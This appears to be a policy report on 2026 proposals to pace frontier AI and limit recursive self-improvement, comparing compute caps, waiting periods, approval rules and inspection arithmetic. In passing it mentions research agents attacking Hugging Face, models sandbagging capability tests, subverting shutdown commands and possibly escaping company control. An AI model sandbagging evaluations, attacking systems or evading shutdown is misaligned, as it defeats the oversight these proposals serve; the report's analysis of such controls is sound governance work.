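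The statement had more than 1,200 signatures a day later and 1,324 by the time Willison wrote about it in early August. Its signatories include Amodei and several of his co-founders, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Tyler Johnston, who runs the AI watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that such agreement was striking in an industry with so many bitter rivalries (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

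That agreement was possible because the request was narrow. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz praises the drafters for separating preparing for a future intervention from calling for one now, and for writing of "pacing" instead of a pause or shutdown. They also did not spell out the full extent of the threat. Mowshowitz would have preferred that they had, but fewer people would have signed. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

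Some signatories clearly want more than the statement requests. In a comment published with it, Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race" towards an intelligence explosion and argues that people must coordinate to slow it down if they are to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, would like companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. The signatures show broad support for having a way to slow AI development, but not how many of the 1,324 signatories would use it this year or what would persuade the rest. The statement contains no trigger, deadline or inspector, and no commitments from companies.

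It did make the subject easier to discuss. A day after publication, Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The same month, an assembly of more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates and experts from three leading AI companies, ended with an appeal for slowing AI and nuclear arms races, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*.

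A letter of early September on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) went further than the employees had and called directly on all frontier laboratories to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate the framework together, and third parties could verify it. They would keep working together until progress on alignment and safety had demonstrably overtaken the race for capability. This gives a slowdown an end point, but there is no common scale for comparing progress in safety with progress in capability.

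### Amodei's three steps

Later in September, Amodei, who had wanted the option to slow down, called for an actual slowdown. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He added that this does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

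His plan has three steps, which he does not insist on taking in strict order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of embedded evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
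3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. As of September, it had promised to let outsiders observe it but not to slow down. The six-week delay to its next pretraining run came in November. The order makes some sense, because rivals have little reason to trust a slowdown nobody can observe, but it also made the most expensive part of the plan depend on other people.

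Amodei is less definite about recursive self-improvement (RSI) than about speed. He writes that developers must pursue RSI "very carefully, if at all", which is consistent with a limit or even a prohibition, but his three steps include neither.

### Two declarations by governments

On 21 September, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its signatories make three requests:

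1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

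The Call opens like the employees' statement, referring to what "industry, governments and society" must do to realise AI's potential. But the employees wanted the option to buy time, and the leaders do not ask for it. They warn that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks, then request testing, reporting and a possible institution, without mentioning automated research or RSI. Even their demand for mandatory testing is ambiguous, because they address it to companies, which can drop their own protocols whenever they choose.

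Twenty-two people signed the Call at its launch, on behalf of the European Commission and 20 countries: Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. The Call stayed open to others, and a day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries.

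Because neither the United States nor China had joined, The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) questioned what global rules could achieve. The companies with the strongest models are American, and their closest foreign competitors are Chinese. The signatories can set conditions for selling AI in their own markets, which together are large. That gives them some influence over products but much less over an American company's internal research.

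Companies and governments signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* at a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted on 9 November. The published text (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Only five of them were among the Call's original signatories. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Hugging Face. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) instead lists six countries and a tenth company, Sakana AI. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

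The declaration is more concrete than the Call in a few places. Developers promise mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use, which would cover research prototypes like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers, and the signatories agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format. However, developers support outside evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the declaration does not cover the speed of research or RSI.

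The French safety group CeSIA criticized the declaration as too weak to be effective. The declaration sets no shared limit on risk, so a company could keep its promise to install an off switch without agreeing when to use it.

### Limiting RSI and stopping it

Some organisations wanted governments to deal with RSI directly. On 24 September, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect issued a joint civil-society statement on it. The same day, FLI's president responded to the speeches at the UN in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). He welcomed the calls for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions.

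Four days later, FLI's policy director made more specific demands in *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026). Brakel called the leaders' proposals "excellent first steps" and urged countries to press companies to limit their use of RSI immediately, until researchers have worked out how to make it safe, a demand taken from Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief. Meanwhile, countries would invest in hardware for verifying a future agreement that includes both the United States and China. Brakel also opposed any "liability shield", a law protecting AI companies from lawsuits over the harm they cause. Companies might well ask for one in return for accepting inspectors.

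The researcher David Krueger, who founded the nonprofit Evitable, gave Nolan a similar reason for a limit, calling it "insane" to hand AI full control of RSI unless the system is clearly aligned. Under both views, RSI could go ahead once a condition is met, which a permanent prohibition would not allow.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) came close to demanding a prohibition in November, just before Anthropic's shares began trading. Its *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) publicised a statement whose signatories reject the company's "reckless bid for technological dominance" and want to curb its political influence. The signatories include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the writer Rutger Bregman, and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face. Aguirre, who also signed, added that Anthropic should immediately stop its "drive for RSI" and should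 push for a law that makes its competitors stop too.

The definition of RSI determines what Anthropic would have to give up. Aguirre's complaint about a "drive" suggests a definition between OpenAI's broad one and Anthropic's strict one. Under that definition, a company may use AI tools but may not work towards removing people from the process. A court would find this hard to apply because the same coding agent can serve both purposes.

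The main texts compare as follows.

| Text | Who speaks | Who should act | What they should do | Trigger | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | FLI and other signatories | All AI labs, or else governments | Stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | None; at once | Nobody named |
| *When AI builds itself*, June 2026 | Anthropic | Developers at or near the frontier | Slow or pause together | Left open | Developers, using systems not yet built |
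| *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, June 2026 | OpenAI | US government and AI companies | Measure progress towards RSI | None needed for measurement | Independent assessors |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Employees of rival companies | US government | Support international work on tools for pacing | Left open | Left open |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Amodei | AI companies and governments | Admit evaluators, limit the rate of progress, seek a global agreement | None; starting now | Embedded evaluators |
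| *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, September 2026 | Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission | Companies, governments and UN members | Test models, share incident reports, explore a new institution | Deployment for tests; capability thresholds for meetings of states | Independent evaluators, perhaps the institution |
| FLI's response to the Call, September 2026 | Brakel | Governments | Press companies to limit RSI | None; at once, until research makes it safe | Hardware, for a later agreement |
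| Paris Declaration, November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | The signatories | Share evaluation methods and warnings, install shutdown mechanisms | Serious incidents for reports | Outside evaluators and national authorities |

Of the 2026 texts, only Amodei's essay and FLI's response call for any immediate slowdown or halt. The broadest coalitions backed the weakest demands, so a long list of signatories is poor evidence of political support for a slowdown.

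### Doubts about Anthropic's motives

Anthropic has had to defend its sincerity since June. It reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, only days before publishing *When AI builds itself*, and Fudan University drew attention to the timing. An essay about technology powerful enough to need a brake can also advertise the company to investors. Max Tegmark, FLI's chair, accuses Anthropic's executives of wearing "two faces", because they warn the public about RSI while describing it to prospective investors as a competitive advantage.

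Those two descriptions are compatible, because a technology can be both profitable and dangerous. If RSI brought no advantage, nobody would need to coordinate to slow it. The timing is also weak evidence, since employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta also signed *Pacing the Frontier* and had nothing to gain from a rival's share price. But they may share other interests with Anthropic, such as a preference for rules that only large companies can afford.

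The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has a better argument, based on Anthropic's record. In 2026 the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy and, by FLI's account, abandoned its promises to pause unsafe development. It could abandon a new commitment too, and in its June offer it said only what it expected to do. Anthropic may be right that a lone pause would mainly let others take the lead, but by that reasoning it would not have to stop while any serious competitor kept going. The embedded evaluators and the November delay are better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than either argument, because they required a sacrifice from Anthropic and did not depend on anyone else.

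### Open-weight rivals

A developer that publishes its models' weights can't meet some requirements that a closed company can. OpenAI can shut down a model on its own servers, but Mistral can't recall copies that people have downloaded. Embedded evaluators can watch how a company trains an open model, but not how people use it after release. Rules that assume developers have such controls could therefore remove the closed companies' cheapest competition, and critics suspect that this is part of the rules' appeal.

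Willison reports that Anthropic did not sign an open letter praising the tradition of building on existing technology. Three days after the letter, Anthropic published its own position. It wrote that it has "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" but wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Such a crackdown could affect open-weight developers that rely on distillation. Amodei also stressed the danger of authoritarian governments building models more powerful than American ones.

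The Paris Declaration partly accounts for the problem. Its shutdown promise covers only operations within a developer's control. The signatories acknowledge the risk from "abliteration", a way of removing a model's safeguards, but want to preserve the benefits of open-weight development. Hugging Face and Mistral signed on those terms.

How much open-weight developers lose depends mostly on where the limit is set. A slowdown that applies only to the most advanced models would help them at first, since the best open-weight models are some months behind and could catch up. A fixed capability threshold would be much worse for them, because they would eventually reach it. If developers had to be able to withdraw any model above the threshold, publishing the weights of such a model would be illegal in practice.

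### Who decides, and whether anyone can write the rules yet

Karpf's objection to letting the industry police itself applies more to some of these calls than to others. The New York letter relies on the companies to negotiate their own framework. Amodei starts with a voluntary commitment and asks governments to extend it. The employees turn to Washington, the 20 countries look to the UN, and Aguirre wants binding legislation. Nearly all of these calls give governments a role, which partly answers Karpf. But if companies supply the evaluations, the thresholds and most of the people who understand them, a government could still end up enforcing the industry's own preferences.

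Critics also doubt that policymakers know enough to write good standards now, and events in the summer of 2026 lent some support to that view. According to Nolan, the Trump administration spent two months restricting and selectively releasing frontier models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI could at first release GPT-5.6 only partially, with tiered restrictions on access, because officials had found capabilities similar to those that prompted the restrictions on Anthropic.

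This is a reason to avoid hasty rules, but also a reason not to wait for perfect ones, because the government intervened without any. Officials could already write reasonable rules for some of the proposed measures without measuring recursive self-improvement. A duty to report serious incidents needs only a workable definition of an incident. Whistleblower protection has precedents in other industries, as does access for evaluators, since supervisors already work inside banks.

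It is much harder to write a rule for when a company should slow down, or when RSI has become safe enough to resume. Türk and Brakel would lift their limit once the necessary research "has been done", and the New York letter's condition is that safety overtakes capability. In both cases, someone would have to decide when the condition was met, while companies with billions of dollars at stake argued that it already had been.

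## Proposed limits on using AI to improve AI

Turning a demand such as "limit RSI" into a rule requires choosing what to restrict. The main proposals restrict different things, and a developer could comply with most of them while improving its models in some other way. They also differ in what an outsider would need to know to verify a company's compliance.

| Limit | What it restricts | What an outsider would have to check |
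|---|---|---|
| Cap on training compute | The size of a training run | How many operations went into the model, including later training |
| Capability threshold | Training or using models above a set level of ability | What the model can do when it tries |
| Speed limit | The rate of improvement | The current rate and the earlier rate, on one agreed scale |
| Waiting period | Research use of a new model for a set time | When training ended, and what the model did inside the company afterwards |
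| Howard's rule | The leading company's research use of its best model | Which model is best, counting unreleased ones, and what its owner does with it |
| Cap on research compute | The share of chips that capability research takes up | What every chip was doing, including rented ones |
| Approval of each successor | Building or using a new model without permission | That no unapproved model exists, and that the approver examined the approved ones |
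| Ban | A whole class of systems | That nobody has built one |

### Caps on training compute

A cap on training compute is the simplest limit to specify. A regulator can estimate a run's compute from the number of weights and training tokens before the run starts. A draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues would impose such a cap.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a reason to expect such limits to work. In its model, better algorithms come from experiments that need compute, so halving the growth of compute also halves the growth of the time horizon. But the model excludes the scenario that most worries people who want to limit RSI, a software-only acceleration in which AI researchers keep finding better algorithms on the same chips.

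A company could also stay under the cap by shifting its effort to work the cap doesn't count. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that most laws on frontier AI assume progress comes from larger pretraining runs, while companies were turning to reasoning at inference time. If the cap counts only pretraining, a developer can do more reinforcement learning. A fixed cap also becomes less restrictive over time. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, then after two years a run at the cap achieves as much as a run nine times larger would have at the start.

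*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* proposes a hard cap on a company's total R&D compute as its main restriction, with a progressive tax on R&D compute below the cap. It treats a cap on single training runs as a backstop.

### Capability thresholds and speed limits

Under a capability threshold, governments would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. The threshold would apply regardless of how a company improved its model. Amodei favours this approach as a general way to pace frontier AI development.

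The difficulty is measuring a model's capabilities. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group where Lifland is a researcher, suggested in *How to pace the US frontier* using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, with some private benchmarks that companies could not train for. A company might still train a model to do badly on tests of AI research. The group thinks auditors could detect this by training the model further on such tasks and having AI reviewers search the company's research for signs of it.

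Under the same proposal, outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the company would have to keep that chance below a limit, for example an average of roughly 1% a month. The AI Futures Project admits that this is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Assessors of AI takeover would have only their own judgment to go on, without the long record of flights and crashes that aviation regulators have, and companies would press them to lower their estimates. By December, Lifland preferred caps on research compute to rules based on safety assessments.

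Forethought's "speed limits" would cap the pace of progress itself. If the limit were three times the earlier pace, the acceleration that Forethought's research note examined, a company that reached it would have to slow down, whether its progress came from AI, staff or chips. This proposal comes closest to what most advocates of pacing want, but it depends on the figure that outsiders are worst at estimating. METR's range for Anthropic was so wide that the company could have been far below or well above a limit of twice the earlier pace.

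### Amodei's waiting period and Anthropic's 14 days

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a "speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement" in the form of a waiting period. A company that trained a model with significantly greater capabilities could not use it to make future frontier models more capable for perhaps 60 to 90 days. An agency could later lengthen the period substantially. Amodei wanted to draw the line somewhere between routine uses of AI, such as writing code to filter data, and a chain of models that build their successors without human understanding.

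Anthropic adopted a much shorter version. As an experiment, it will keep each model that advances the frontier out of capabilities research for the first 14 days after training. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company may lengthen the wait, and describes the difference between 14 and 60 days as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals.

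Anthropic also delayed the start of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if safety and security are not good enough by then. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference to safety work. The company also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The delay postpones one training run and leaves the company free to do research with its existing models, whereas the 14-day rule allows training but restricts what a finished model may do.

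### What a wait adds over six generations

Suppose each generation of models takes four months, so that six generations take two years. If research stops completely during each wait, the total delay is six times the length of one wait. In practice, the company would continue research with its older models. If it works at a fraction f of its normal speed while it waits, a wait of w days delays research by (1 − f) · w days per generation. If a new model makes research 25% faster than the previous one did, f is 1/1.25, or 0.8.

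| Wait | Extra time if research stops | Extra time if older models keep up 80% of the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 84 days | 17 days |
| 60 days | 360 days | 72 days |
| 90 days | 540 days | 108 days |

With a 90-day wait, the two years become almost three and a half if research stops, but only about two years and four months if older models do most of the work. (These figures count a wait after the sixth model too. Anyone who stops counting when that model is finished should take off a sixth.)

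A waiting period sets a company back further when progress is faster. If each new model doubled the pace of research, f would fall to 0.5 and the 60-day wait would add 180 days. If generations shrank to one month, a company with a 60-day wait would be working with models about two generations old. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a reactor, and the comparison fits in this respect, because the rule restrains a fast loop more than a slow one. People who doubt that RSI will be fast should therefore expect the rule to cause little delay.

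### Estimates of the delay

Using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI R&D by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by two and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are medians of wide distributions, and they assume that the longer wait takes effect in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous.

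Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The two sets of results agree quite well, but any error in the shared model would affect both. In both, the delay is small because the best AI model that has finished its wait is only slightly worse than the newest one.

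Lifland's median estimate for the pretraining delay is only two to three days because he assumes that Anthropic's other R&D continues. The company can keep looking for better algorithms, so its next run may start late but use better methods. The estimate covers only when dangerous capabilities arrive, but Anthropic said it delayed the run to improve its security and alignment. Fixing 18,000 security issues could reduce the risk even if dangerous capabilities arrived no later.

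Häggström finds the 14-day offer almost too inadequate for words. He supposes that AI is six generations from being able to escape Anthropic's control and that no progress happens during the waits. The rule would then delay that point by 84 days, as the table shows, and he suspects the real number of generations is far smaller. He also objects that Amodei considers 60 to 90 days desirable but will not adopt a wait of that length without guarantees that competitors will do the same. Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world has to take every chance to delay that, unconditionally.

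If anything, the arithmetic favors Anthropic, because research will continue during the waits. A 14-day wait is nearly useless for gaining time and makes more sense as a rehearsal. Lifland, who wants far more than Amodei does, also values the practice it gives. A company that cannot keep a model out of its own research for two weeks would certainly fail to do so for three months.

### When the clock starts

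The start of a waiting period is hard to define because developers save many versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and may start using one long before the last is saved. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a rule that an auditor could check. For each checkpoint, the company files a hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the exact weights. It may then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days has passed, starting at 10 and perhaps rising to 90. The rule applies to a family of models once one of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to finish its wait. In an emergency, the auditor could end a named checkpoint's wait early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

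The proposal has a large exception. Training a checkpoint further does not count as using it, because banning this would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing. But a company could keep one model in reinforcement learning for months and make it much better without "using" it. A company could also file a checkpoint every week. After the first wait, it would always have a recent model available, so the wait would only keep it a constant time behind the frontier.

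A longer lag between training a model and using it for AI R&D would matter more. The AI Futures Project suggested allowing only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to do this work. Customers would then probably get new models before the company's own researchers could use them for AI R&D, whereas researchers now get them first. The lag would also delay any opportunity for a model capable of sabotaging AI research to do so.

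### Rules about who may use the best model

Jeremy Howard's alternative would bar the company with the best model from using it for frontier research, but require the company to let everyone else do so. Howard (2026) proposed the rule in June and accused Anthropic of doing the opposite. Under this rule, rivals could use the model to push the frontier forward themselves. The rule also gives the leading company good reasons to hide its lead. It could keep its strongest model out of the public rankings, or let a rival stay narrowly ahead in them.

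Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, offers a version that would limit companies to publicly released models for internal R&D, so nobody would need to know who is ahead. Between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on the company's capability index, so the rule would have had a real effect. But it would also give a company that wanted to use a dangerous model for its own research a reason to release it. A company could satisfy the wording with a token release at a price nobody would pay. Brinton does not expect the rule to slow AI enough on its own.

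### Limits on the share of research compute

A company could also keep using its newest models, but on fewer chips. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log and classify every job on their chips and regularly publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. In their illustrative example, capabilities research takes 64% of compute and serving customers takes 19%. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year, several times as long as the proposed waits.

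Other modelling supports a large effect, though a less than proportional one. *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute* estimates that a company with a tenth of the R&D compute would take about six times as long to go through the period of rapid AI-driven progress, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. R&D compute here includes the chips that run AI systems doing research, as well as those used for experiments and final training runs. A cut therefore slows progress more as AI takes over the research, because it reduces the number of AI researchers as well as the number of experiments.

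The cap's effect depends heavily on which jobs count as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean include any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and concede that there are many edge cases. They also worry about misclassified work and research on outside computers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, the fuller version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that the basic audit would not withstand the pressure of a real slowdown, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. Because the cap limits research to a share of compute, a developer that doubles its chips can double its research under the same 15%.

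The AI Futures Project's August plan addresses the classification problem by reducing the incentive to label capabilities research as safety research. Companies would devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and 25% to safety research, and would have to publish the safety work. A company that used its safety compute to improve capabilities would therefore pay the full cost but share the benefit with every competitor.

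Requiring a minimum amount of compute for safety research does not by itself slow a company's AI development. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, points out that a company can use chips that would have served customers and still reach new capabilities on the same dates. Even so, in Gan's model, if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, early safety research on those chips lowers it to 51%. The figures depend on how productive safety research turns out to be, which nobody knows, but they illustrate that slowing down and reducing risk are separate aims.

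elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, consider compute caps about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag has more effect once AI does most of the work. On 8 December, State Senator Josh Becker introduced a California bill, SB 27, that does combine them, starting on 1 April 2027. It leaves the percentage and the length of the lag open. A federal law on Amodei's model would leave room for such a bill, since he wants it to be mainly a floor that states can exceed, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes with approval.

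Both of SB 27's limits apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and this threshold could weaken them. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27*, and some of them advised one of its sponsors, but they think a new model below the threshold could probably already beat the older, larger models that a lag of several months would allow. A company could then comply while doing its research with small new models. It might also leave the research to start-ups, which the limits do not cover, and benefit from the results. Independent checks of the compute figures would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect.

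### Approval of each successor

Under an approval rule, a company could not train a new frontier model or use it internally without prior approval. Amodei's outline comes close to this by letting the government block internal training and deployment that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process. This is a veto, so a company could proceed unless officials objected. A licence would put the burden of getting approval on the company, and training and internal use would have to wait whenever the licensing office fell behind.

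Lifland supports the veto but expects disputes over decisions, because the science of risk assessment is not yet advanced enough to settle them. A company could also technically comply by calling its next model an update to the last one. If the old model had written the test results and the summary, an approver who read only those would be relying on the old model's assessment of the new one. An inspector would therefore need to check not only that the approver signed, but also what they examined and whether they had ever refused approval.

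Fist and Khan's recommendations for the Institute for Progress would impose none of these limits yet. They start with transparency about automated research and would restrict only the most dangerous kinds, if necessary. Transparency would require an outsider to check that a company had reported all its automated research. Restricting the dangerous kinds would require knowing each project's purpose, which a company can describe in many ways.

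### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the strictest limits in September 2026, in a bill that has not become law. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill from Sanders's Senate office, describes a ban on developing or deploying any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The ban would also cover any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Advanced AI development would pause until a new cabinet-level agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty".

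The bill also outlaws systems with certain "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The office's summary does not list these traits, but it names subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks as two dangerous capabilities that the agency would have developers remove. OpenAI's agents had shown the cyberattack capability at Hugging Face. Reason's objection that the bill would criminalise today's AI is also plausible under the main definition, since current models match people on a broad range of tasks.

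After the pause ended, the ban would restrict which models companies could build, but not how they built them. A company could let AI do all its research if every model stayed below the ban's capability threshold. It could also divide abilities among several specialised systems, though the ban might cover some of these under the words "easily be modified". Inspectors would have to establish what a model could do after modification as well as what it can do now, which is harder than an ordinary capability test. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on RSI a priority for the next Congress. That ban would address the research process directly, but it would need a workable definition of RSI.

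## What it takes to verify a commitment

Suppose a company promises to keep its new model out of AI research for 60 days. Disclosure means the company reports how it used the model. Detection means an outsider finds evidence of a violation, such as a log showing that the model designed a training run in the second week. Verification means outsiders get enough evidence to conclude that the company kept its promise. Enforcement means the company faces a consequence, such as a fine, if it broke the promise.

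Anthropic describes detectability as a lower standard than verifiability. A system may catch some violations and still give little assurance when it finds none, unless the verifier knows how likely the system was to detect a violation.

Disclosure can help even when it is false. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that a detailed report forces a dishonest state to tell detailed lies, which are easier to disprove. Syria, for example, said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the purpose as acid filtration. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons, concluded that Syria had very probably been building a secret reactor.

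The IAEA also separates verification from enforcement. It reports serious cases to the United Nations, and governments decide what to do. It can report a state without proof of a weapons programme if it can't verify that the state is complying. Without such a rule in an AI agreement, a company could avoid being reported by keeping poor records.

### Declared and undeclared activity

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out two things a verifier has to establish. The first is that declared activity is what the company or country says it is, and within the rules. The second is that there is no undeclared activity, either in data centres the verifier knows about or in hidden ones. The IAEA makes the same distinction when it checks whether a state's declaration is both correct and complete.

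Completeness is harder to check. Inspectors at a declared site know where to look and what to compare with the records, but undeclared activity could be anywhere else, and finding nothing in one building doesn't prove that the next is empty. A sensible violator will also choose whichever violation is least likely to be caught. If inspectors would catch a false declaration 95% of the time but a hidden data centre only 20% of the time, the whole system has about a 20% chance of catching a violator who knows this.

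Nuclear safeguards failed in this way. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert enough material for a bomb from a facility under the IAEA's standard safeguards. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities instead, and the inspectors missed them. Iraq had nearly made a weapon by 1991, working partly in buildings next to those inspectors visited. The IAEA then negotiated stronger agreements, called Additional Protocols, which let inspectors visit almost any location in a state. The agency still gets most of its leads on secret sites from national intelligence agencies. For 2021, it had not finished evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with these agreements had undeclared material or activities.

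In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) writes that secret data centres are also the hardest problem in checking limits on AI research. Scher cites a study which found that developing about half of the innovations behind two large language models required less computing capacity than eight H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip). Eight H100s fit in one server, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But a secret project would eventually need more chips to test its ideas at large scale, and that would make it easier to find.

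Recursive self-improvement makes secret AI projects harder to find. Today, such a project needs both chips and people who can advance frontier AI, of whom there are a few thousand to tens of thousands. Intelligence agencies can watch for either. Once AI can do the research, the project needs only the chips.

### The arithmetic of inspections

Even at the right site, an inspection can miss a violation. Let q be the chance that one inspection finds it. If inspections are independent of each other, all n of them miss it with probability (1 − q)^n, so:

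chance of detection = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 0.1, a single inspection has only a 10% chance of detecting the violation, but 22 inspections have about a 90% chance. Reaching 95% takes 29 inspections, and reaching 99% takes 44. The IAEA's target is 90–95% for the most sensitive material at declared facilities, so even weak inspections can meet a demanding standard if there are enough of them.

The formula fails if the inspections are not independent. Suppose q is 0.1 because one violator in ten makes a mistake that the inspectors' method can detect. The other nine have hidden their work in ways the method never detects, so the chance of detection is still 10% after 22 visits. Inspectors would do better to add a different kind of evidence, such as interviews with staff, than to repeat the same visit.

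More inspections also mean more false alarms. If one of 1,000 sites is breaking the rules and a test wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites, it will flag about ten innocent sites. Even if the test always catches the violator, only about one alarm in eleven will be real. If inspectors visit every site 22 times, and each visit to an innocent site has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, nearly 200 innocent sites will be flagged at least once.

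A second test of a different kind solves much of this problem. If inspectors apply it only to the 11 flagged sites, and it also wrongly flags 1% of innocent ones, they should expect about 0.1 innocent sites to fail both tests. Nuclear verifiers similarly use cheap, unreliable signals such as satellite images and tips to choose a site, then send inspectors to check it. In AI, shutting down a data centre after one failed test would usually punish an innocent company. Baker and colleagues suggest increasingly severe steps, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, a temporary shutdown of the chips or a partial penalty.

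### Detection in time

A verifier that is certain to find a violation eventually may still find it too late. The IAEA therefore tries to detect a diversion of nuclear material before the state could finish a weapon, which means inspecting every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. It also defines a "significant quantity" of material, its estimate of what one weapon requires, which is 8 kg for plutonium. Advisers proposed numbers for these goals in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements, according to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Critics think that a weapon could take as little as an eighth of the official quantity and that modern enrichment is too fast for the inspection schedule.

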